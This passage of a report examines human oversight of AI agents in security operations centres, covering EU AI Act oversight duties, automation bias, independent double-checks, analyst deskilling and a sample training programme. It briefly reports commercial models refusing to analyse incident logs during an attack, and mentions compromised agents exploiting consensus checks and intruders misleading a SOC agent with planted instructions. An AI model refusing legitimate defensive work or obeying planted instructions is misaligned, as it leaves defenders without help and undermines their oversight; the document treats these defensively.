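The Act's oversight duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply in August 2026 to most of the uses the Act lists, such as critical infrastructure and biometrics, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates from 2 August 2028. Once the duties apply, companies that break them can be fined up to €15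 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover.

### Article 14, clause by clause

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. Providers can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Most SOC tools will not have to comply, but the list is still useful for checking any approval screen.

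| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean for the backup account |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that the tool cannot see which servers depend on an account |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Keep checking after a long run of correct proposals |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know whether "99% confidence" describes this network or an average of all customers |
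| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Leave the account open, or re-enable it |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Halt the agent without leaving half the servers changed |

None of these clauses requires a person to approve each action. A system with a human on the loop could comply if the overseer can interrupt it and reverse its output in time. If nobody can reverse an action, clause (d) is useful only before the system acts.

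A provider could meet clause (b) with a warning about over-reliance, and the overseer could remember the warning and still approve everything. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), argue that the Act puts too much of the duty to address automation bias on providers, because the deployer's working conditions also cause it. They propose that technical standards refer to current research on how people use AI and hold both providers and deployers accountable.

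### What Article 26 asks of deployers

Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

The article covers two of the four conditions for an effective review, authority by name and skill through competence and training. Article 14 covers information, but neither article lists time. A regulator might read "necessary support" to include enough colleagues to share the work, but the requirement does not specify how many decisions a person may have to make in an hour. A deployer could appoint a well-trained analyst with full authority, send them 500 requests a day and still arguably comply.

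### Two people for one identification

Article 14(5) of the Act adds a requirement for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people, usually at a distance, by comparing their face or another physical trait with a database. A deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

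The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a face scan that unlocks a door. EU or national lawmakers can also waive it for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where they consider it disproportionate. Such waivers could exempt many of the organisations most likely to use the systems the rule covers.

Under Recital 73, the two people may work for the same organisation, one of them may be the system's operator, and an automatic log entry for each verification may be enough. The article requires them to verify "separately" but does not expressly forbid showing the second person what the first decided.

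### Crews and nurses

A SOC could borrow the idea and require two approvals before disabling a backup account, though it is not clear that this would catch more errors.

*Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone on a simulated flight task, using a computer monitoring aid that sometimes failed. It counted omission errors, where people missed a problem because the aid had not flagged it, and commission errors, where they followed the aid although other instruments contradicted it. Crews made both kinds as often as individuals did. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, so the awareness that clause (b) requires may reduce only commission errors.

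These crews were students, but Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the wider research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals. They were also more pessimistic about training, which they thought could not prevent this bias.

Accountability worked better in another experiment. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that people showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A SOC that praises analysts only for closing tickets quickly makes them answerable for speed instead.

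Hospitals have much more experience with second checks, because many require two nurses to check certain medicines. In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020) reviewed 13 studies and found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to children in hospital. The nurses nearly always carried out the double-checks their hospital required, but these were rarely independent. Usually one nurse told the other what to expect, and these "primed" checks showed no benefit over a single check. The study was observational, so the nurses being compared may have differed in other ways.

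Results were more encouraging in a simulation by Douglass and colleagues (2018), which randomly assigned 43 pairs of nurses to single or double checks and planted two errors. Double-checking raised detection of a wrong dose from 9% to 33%, and of a wrong vial from 54% to 100%. The sample was small and the estimates were very imprecise. Still, a second check can evidently work, but two-thirds of the double-checking group still missed the wrong dose.

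### When a second check is independent

Suppose each approver misses a share m of dangerous actions, and either can refuse. The share that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if one person's miss says nothing about the other's, and 1 if they always miss the same actions. With m = 40%:

| Arrangement | Dangerous actions that get through |
|---|---|
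| One approver | 40% |
| Two approvers, independent errors (ρ = 0) | 16% |
| Two approvers, partly shared errors (ρ = 0.5) | 28% |
| Two approvers, identical errors (ρ = 1) | 40% |

Approvers may also check less carefully because they expect a colleague to catch mistakes. If that raised each approver's miss rate from 40% to 63%, two approvers would together miss about 40%, the same as one working alone, even if their errors were independent. Review would still take twice as much staff time, and two people who each wrongly refuse 3% of harmless requests would together refuse about 6%.

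Two approvers are not independent if they read the same AI summary, because an omission in the summary misleads both. They are also not independent if the second approver sees the first one's verdict, or is a junior colleague who would hesitate to overrule it. According to Central Command's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, the Patriot batteries and their command centre each took the others' error as confirmation.

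Adding a different kind of reviewer does not guarantee independent errors either, since the dangerous commands that Anthropic's classifier missed also seemed harder for people to spot. The Five Eyes agencies recommend agreement among AI agents for moderate-stakes actions, but this has the same weakness if the agents run on the same model. The agencies also warn that a compromised agent can exploit consensus mechanisms.

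In an independent check of the backup account, the two reviewers would use different evidence. The analyst could judge whether an intruder has the password, and the person who runs the servers could judge what will stop working if the account is disabled. Neither should see the other's answer before giving their own. This takes longer than two approvals on the same screen, so it is realistic only for the few actions that can wait.

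### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, doubts that such rules protect people. He examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some stress that officials may overrule the algorithm, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful".

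Green first argues that the policies depend on people recognising and correcting an algorithm's errors, which research suggests they mostly can't do. People defer to bad advice, and when they overrule the algorithm, they are often wrong to. Second, he argues that if oversight does not work, requiring it gives a false sense of security. An agency can then adopt a flawed algorithm that it could not otherwise have justified, because a person will supposedly catch the mistakes. When a mistake gets through, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

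Elish (2019) calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system's failure much as the front of a car absorbs a collision. The tactical director whom an Army board wanted to reprimand over the F/A-18 shootdown came close to being one.

Green wrote about government decisions about people, such as whom to release before trial, where even the right answer may be disputed. In a SOC, investigators can often establish later whether a laptop was compromised, so it is easier to measure whether review works. His evidence also does not show that removing the person is safer, which depends on what replaces them. But his argument about legitimacy applies well to SOCs. A vendor whose product wrongly disables accounts can promise that a human approves every action, but a buyer who accepts this still gets a product that makes those errors, and the buyer's staff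 must catch them.

Green proposes reversing the burden of proof, so that an agency would have to justify using an algorithm and give evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would review both before adoption. Other researchers have tried to specify what such evidence should cover. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that overseers need enough power over the system, access to the relevant facts, self-control and intentions that suit the role. Langer, Baum and Schlicker propose studying oversight with signal detection theory, as researchers have done with baggage screening.

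A SOC could test its reviewers with planted requests before giving an agent access to critical actions. If reviewers caught 14 out of 14, the SOC could be 95% confident that their catch rate was above about 80%. To show with the same confidence that the rate was above 95%, they would need to catch 59 out of 59. These figures hold only if the planted requests resemble real ones and reviewers face their normal workload. Neither Article 14 nor the Five Eyes guidance sets a minimum catch rate, so the organisation has to choose one before the test. If its reviewers don't reach that rate, it should stop counting their approval as protection, and either improve the evidence they see or withdraw the agent's permission to take the action.

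## How analysts' jobs, skills and training are changing

An organisation that tests its reviewers also needs a way to train those who do badly. Much of that training used to happen on the job in SOCs, where new analysts learned judgement by triaging alerts, but AI tools now do a growing share of the triage.

### What juniors learn from harmless alerts

A new analyst usually starts in tier 1. Suppose an alert shows that a finance server sent a large file abroad overnight. The analyst escalates it, and a tier-2 colleague explains that this is the monthly payroll transfer to a processor in Ireland. A month later, the analyst recognises the destination and closes the alert. The month after that, the file goes to a different address, so the analyst has good reason to escalate the alert again.

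A junior analyst who handles 40 alerts a shift and works 200 shifts a year sees 8,000 alerts. In the SOC that Yang's group measured, only about 0.01% of alerts were related to a true attack, so this analyst would see one such alert about every 15 months. The old apprenticeship therefore taught mostly what normal activity looks like, which is useful, as the baggage experiments with harmless items showed.

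If an AI does the triage, a junior analyst may see only the alerts it considers suspicious, each with a verdict attached. They would no longer see thousands of harmless examples or get practice deciding alone. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) argues, without data from SOCs, that a coming generation will be able to operate powerful agents but will lack the knowledge to debug them when they fail.

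Some practitioners report the opposite. One security chief told Thurner and colleagues that an AI training assistant had made onboarding much faster, especially in an Indian office with high staff turnover. An engineer at another organisation liked that juniors could ask a language model instead of interrupting senior staff. That saves senior staff time, but it may also eliminate conversations like the one about the payroll transfer. Several interviewees thought that only experts could reliably spot a model's errors, which is hard to reconcile with the view that models help juniors most.

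### Changes so far, and forecasts

ISC2, a membership body that certifies security professionals, surveyed 856 of them in May 2026. Over the previous year, 65% said they had spent more time deciding when to trust or act on an AI's recommendations, and 63% said they had spent more time checking its output. Hands-on work showed no clear trend, with 35% doing less of it, 32% more and 33% the same amount. All respondents used AI at work, so the results do not cover teams that don't, and the changes are respondents' own estimates.

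In the same survey, 56% of respondents said that AI had reduced the need for entry-level positions, while 12% said it had increased it. These figures are impressions rather than counts of jobs. Respondents split almost evenly on whether AI had reduced hands-on learning where they worked (37% said yes, 36% no).

The SANS Institute surveyed more than 900 security leaders and human-resources staff, who are close to hiring decisions. According to SC Media's *AI-related job cuts mostly hit entry-level roles, as AI skills become essential* (2026), 39% reported no AI-related reductions in roles. Entry-level analysts were the group most often affected (32%), followed by threat-intelligence analysts (26%) and incident responders (22%). A reduction could be a layoff, a hiring freeze or a merger of two roles. SANS sells training, so it benefits if employers worry about skills.

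SiliconANGLE's *AI skills in cybersecurity job postings doubled as junior hiring stalls* (2026) reports that the share of G7 security job postings asking for AI skills rose from 14.2% to 28.5% in a year. Overall demand grew by 9.5%, but junior hiring did not keep pace with the demand for AI skills. A recruiter quoted by Infosecurity Magazine likewise thinks AI has changed whom employers look for without necessarily reducing vacancies. However, employers can add "AI skills" to an advertisement without changing the job itself.

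Yong Wong, Luo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 28 professionals from 26 organisations for *The Impact of Emerging AI Practices on the Cybersecurity Workforce*. At least 24 of the organisations therefore supplied only one interviewee, whose account might not match a colleague's. Interviews like these are better for identifying the ways jobs are changing than for estimating how many have changed.

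It's also unclear whether AI has made the job easier. In ISC2's survey, 48% said AI had reduced their work-related stress and 32% said it had increased it. Of those with more stress, 76% had spent extra time deciding whether to trust the AI, compared with 57% of those with less stress, though a heavy workload could explain both the stress and the extra time. *AI adoption rises as cybersecurity staff feel squeezed* (Tarre, 2026) reports that in a separate survey by ISSA, a professional association, and the research company Omdia, 68% said the job had become harder over two years. That survey had 380 respondents, according to Cybersecurity Dive. They were describing the job as a whole, so their answers do not show that AI made it harder.

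The shortage of future experts is still a forecast. James Lyne, chief executive of SANS, warned that without enough people learning foundational skills now, "we don't have seniors and experts later". Nearly half of the SANS respondents already found senior and expert roles the hardest to fill. But SANS counts people as senior after 10 to 15 years' experience, so today's senior staff started long before AI agents did any triage. AI cannot have caused the current shortage by taking their first jobs, although it could make the next one worse. The 48% of ISC2 respondents who said AI had made them more optimistic about their careers were also making a prediction.

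### Endoscopists who went back to working unaided

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches live video of the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks suspicious areas on the screen, but doctors still did some examinations without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared unaided examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after.

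| Examinations | Patients | Share in whom doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided, before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Unaided, after the AI arrived | 648 | 22.4% |
| With the AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the fall.

Lost skill is only one possible explanation, because the researchers did not randomly assign patients to the periods before and after the centres introduced the AI. The patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas. The centres also did more examinations in that period (1,382, up from 795), and busier doctors may have searched less carefully. The last row of the table gives some support to these objections, because even with the AI, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than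 they had unaided a few months earlier. No one tested whether detection recovered after a period without the AI.

The study gives SOCs a reason to measure how well analysts perform without automated help, but SOCs can't use it to predict how far that performance will fall. Endoscopists search moving images in real time, whereas analysts can usually stop and open another log. The endoscopists' task may be closer to that of an analyst who scans a long list of events and has come to expect the important ones to be highlighted.

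A study of airline pilots suggests that people who rely on automation retain manual skills better than reasoning skills. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising instrument failures. An analyst may likewise remember for years how to isolate a laptop but lose the habit of working out what an intruder has done. Practising only which buttons to press would not reveal that loss.

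### Programmers who learned with an AI at hand

Junior analysts may never acquire a skill that experienced analysts can lose. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested for Anthropic whether using AI can keep people from learning a new skill. They recruited 52 mostly junior programmers who used Python regularly but did not know Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. Everyone had to build two small features with Trio and then take a quiz on it without AI. The researchers randomly chose who could use an AI assistant while building the features.

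Programmers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67%. The group with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. The quiz gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill people need to notice when an AI's code is wrong. Those who worked without AI ran into more errors and had to solve them, much as the junior analyst learned from escalating the payroll transfer.

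Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who asked it conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves averaged 65% or more, while those who handed over the whole task averaged below 40%. But the programmers chose their own approach, so better learners may simply have asked better questions. Some of these subgroups also had only two to four people.

The experiment is stronger evidence than the endoscopy study because it used random assignment, and Anthropic had no commercial reason to want this result. But it covered only one short task with a quiz straight afterwards, and nobody knows how the two groups would have compared after a month. The participants were in a similar position to an analyst learning an unfamiliar network. But a program with an error often crashes, while a junior analyst who closes an attack as harmless may see no sign of the mistake, so analysts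 depend more on somebody telling them they were wrong.

There is very little direct evidence from security learners. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one undergraduate who was new to security competitions and surveyed 29 people who had attempted the same challenges. One learner's experience can show how AI might help, but the study did not include a comparable person learning without it.

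### The new work, task by task

Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* describes a shift "from manual execution to strategic orchestration". In a SOC, this requires people who know how to do a few tasks. The NICE Workforce Framework for Cybersecurity, a NIST catalogue, describes security work in statements of tasks, knowledge and skills, which it groups into work roles. One person can hold several work roles, which are not the same as job titles. The roles in this table are approximate matches, not an official NIST mapping.

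| Task | With the backup account | Closest NICE work role |
|---|---|---|
| Set limits on the agent | Remove its permission to disable accounts that run backups, and name who can stop it | Systems Security Management |
| Check a claim against its source | Open the login record behind "someone used the password abroad" | Defensive Cybersecurity |
| Test the system on known cases | Replay past intrusions and harmless look-alikes after every model update | Systems Testing and Evaluation |
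| Decide when to overrule it | Keep the account open because the "foreign" login came from a new backup provider | Incident Response |
| Record why | Save the evidence and the AI's original verdict with the ticket | Incident Response, with Security Control Assessment for the later audit |

Banstola and colleagues quote messages in which university analysts checked their AI companion's work. One analyst asked whether it had also looked in Microsoft Defender. Another pointed out that a search had found nothing because the agent had looked at only one kind of log. A third wanted a longer time window. To notice these gaps, an analyst has to know what a complete investigation includes, and most people learn that by doing investigations. This is a stronger reason to keep teaching juniors to triage by hand than the possibility that the AI will stop working.

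Another message told the Companion to change the report to recommend blocking the tunnel service. The analyst may have been right, but an instruction like this doesn't explain the change to an auditor. A short required field, such as "evidence the AI lacked", would help auditors and show the agent's maintainers what information to give it next.

The NCSC advises organisations to name who can stop the agent. ISACA, a professional association, says they should also know under what conditions and how soon that person can act. Half of ISC2's respondents said their organisation ultimately holds the human decision-maker accountable for an AI's wrong recommendation. Yet 24% said they often or very often have to act on AI output without fully understanding how the AI produced it. If a job description makes analysts answerable for the outcome, it should also give them time to check the AI's recommendation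 and permission to refuse it.

Yaich, Balondrade and colleagues, in *Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration For Augmented Cybersecurity Operations*, propose making this supervision a separate SOC function. They list 29 existing functions, from choosing data sources to sharing intelligence, and add a thirtieth called "Agent Collaboration and Oversight". It has an operational side, in which analysts reason alongside an agent during an incident, and a design side, in which people configure what agents may do. Different people could handle the two sides, since a shift analyst who is questioning an agent's verdict should probably not be rewriting its permissions at the same time.

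The paper proposes a classification and does not test whether SOCs with such a function make fewer mistakes. Yaich and colleagues also rate the execution of cyber actions as a strong candidate for automation because it takes little thought. The control-room experiment described earlier is a reason for caution, because people who no longer carried out actions themselves recovered worse when the automation failed.

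Making AI oversight a named function lets an organisation assign hours and training to it, but an organisation can easily add the function to a role without training anyone to do it. According to SC Media, SANS Institute's *The Evolving Cyber Workforce* (2026) reports that many more organisations now use workforce frameworks, but only 20% train all staff in AI security and another 18% train only their security team.

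### What skilled supervision looked like in a competition

In a capture-the-flag competition, teams earn points by breaking into deliberately flawed systems to find hidden text called a flag. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) studied 41 of the 95 participants in a 24-hour university competition with 17 new challenges. They gave these participants an AI assistant and analysed 2,299 chat messages.

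The more expert participants gave the AI assistant more technical detail and got better results. Less expert participants tended to go "answer shopping", repeating a request until the assistant produced something that looked right. Many teams had planned to work with the AI step by step but handed over whole tasks as the pressure grew. Participants trusted its output less after using it, especially those who knew more about the subject.

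In Tang and colleagues' study, participants with little security knowledge but much AI experience achieved competitive scores, while those with intermediate security knowledge who were new to AI solved few challenges. However, the study measured AI experience by asking how many security challenges people had solved with AI, so the measure partly reflects skill at competitions. Only three of the 41 participants counted as security experts.

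AI agents also attempted the same challenges without human help. The best would have come second overall, with 4,900 of 7,700 points, for about $96 in computing costs. This suggests that adding a person does not always improve the result. Poor instructions and missing context often held the human teams back more than the model's reasoning did.

In a competition, a team learns whether a flag is right as soon as it submits it, so answer shopping wastes time but is otherwise fairly harmless. An analyst in a SOC who reruns an investigation until the agent returns a "benign" verdict gets no such correction, and the ticket looks the same as any other. A SOC could keep every run and review those where the verdict changed without any change in the evidence.

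### Which training has evidence behind it

Hawley wanted Patriot crews to practise on difficult cases, but he had no trained and untrained groups to compare. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) made that comparison in *Misuse of automated decision aids*. Their 24 participants ran a simulated process plant with a computer aid that diagnosed faults. Everyone knew the aid could be wrong, but only one group saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. That group later checked more of the relevant evidence before accepting the aid's advice.

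They still did not check everything, and the researchers cautioned that such training might not remove the risk completely. More checking also does not necessarily lead to fewer wrong decisions. Still, the experiment suggests that training should let analysts catch an AI making a mistake, because warning them that it sometimes makes mistakes is less effective.

Another approach is to redesign the interface rather than train the analyst. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had 199 people use a simulated AI to choose substitutes for ingredients in meals. Some had to decide before they saw its suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Together, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with just showing the suggestion and an explanation. The designs that helped most were also the least liked. The benefit was greater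 for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so it may be smallest for the SOC analysts who need it most.

Deciding before seeing an AI's answer can make people too stubborn. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less willing to ask a colleague for a second opinion. They did not take longer, although extra time is a common objection to this design. A SOC that uses it would need a rule that sends disagreements between analyst and AI to somebody else.

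General courses on AI seem to offer limited protection against bad AI advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken 20 hours of training in the use of AI. All received a language model's advice on six written cases, but for half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. The study had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

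None of these experiments used security analysts, and none followed people for months. Only opinion supports much of the training that employers are now being advised to buy. ISC2's respondents called for courses in AI tools and prompt writing, and Thurner's interviewees suggested regular awareness training. In the ISSA and Omdia survey, 54% of those entering the profession rated an apprenticeship, internship or mentor among the most valuable ways to build a career. These people may well be right, but their opinions don't show whether such training improves what analysts can detect.

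Training also cannot address every cause of over-reliance. The practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed attributed it to inexperience, growing familiarity with the tool, time pressure, exhaustion and a weaker sense of personal responsibility when the AI shares the decision. A course might help with the first two, but the others depend on staffing and on how managers treat analysts who refuse to approve an action.

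### An example programme for one SOC team

The following programme is an illustration, and no SOC has tested it as a whole. It assumes a team of eight analysts, three of them juniors, and an AI agent that drafts a verdict on every alert. It aims to build a resilient human-AI team, meaning one that still detects and corrects errors when its AI is wrong, compromised or unavailable.

| Element | What the team does | Evidence for it | Measure |
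|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided triage | For an hour a day, juniors judge alerts with the AI's draft hidden | Programmers learned more without AI | Catch rate and false alarms on old alerts with known outcomes |
| Deciding first | Before any critical action, the analyst records a decision and only then sees the AI's | Less reliance on wrong advice in the meal experiment | Right decisions changed to wrong ones, and wrong to right |
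| Seeded AI errors | Each analyst gets two faulty drafts a week, based on closed tickets | More checking in the process-plant experiment | Errors caught, and sound drafts wrongly rejected |
| Work without the AI | The team works half a day a month unaided, including a staged intrusion | Suggestive findings from endoscopists and pilots | Time to contain the intrusion, and attacker's steps found |

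The amounts are guesses because no experiment has established how much practice analysts need. The three elements that take regular time would use about 104 of the team's 1,280 working hours a month, or 8%, plus the time to prepare the cases. Deciding first adds little time if analysts do it only for critical actions.

During the unaided hour, the AI's draft should appear as soon as the junior has recorded a verdict and a reason. If the junior and the AI disagree, a senior analyst discusses the alert with the junior. This restores the feedback that escalation used to provide and protects the organisation if the junior has missed an attack. The test on old alerts needs a fair number of real intrusions, so it is better for tracking a person's progress than for predicting how many attacks they will stop, as with an airport certification test.

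The faulty drafts should contain errors that agents actually make, such as an invented domain name, a lookup the agent never made or malware attributed to the wrong machine. As with threat image projection, the system reveals each test immediately. At two drafts a week, each analyst sees 26 in a quarter. If an analyst catches about 70%, the margin of error is roughly 18 percentage points either way, which is too wide to rank analysts. For the whole team's 208 drafts, the margin is about 6 points, which is narrow enough to detect a large change.

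On the half-day without AI, the agent can keep running with its output hidden. A colleague outside the exercise watches that output and steps in if the agent flags something serious that the team has missed. Automatic quarantine of known malware stays on, since switching it off would expose the organisation for no training benefit. The team should do its first exercise before the AI arrives, if that is still possible. Without that baseline, nobody will be able to tell whether skills have declined.

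This practice matters even if the AI is usually better than the analysts. During an attack, Hugging Face's responders found that commercial models refused to analyse their logs. An intruder could also leave the AI running but mislead it with planted instructions, which might be harder to notice than an outage. Once a quarter, the staged intrusion could include an agent that labels every step of the attack harmless. The team would record how long someone took to stop relying on the agent and whether that person knew how to shut it off.
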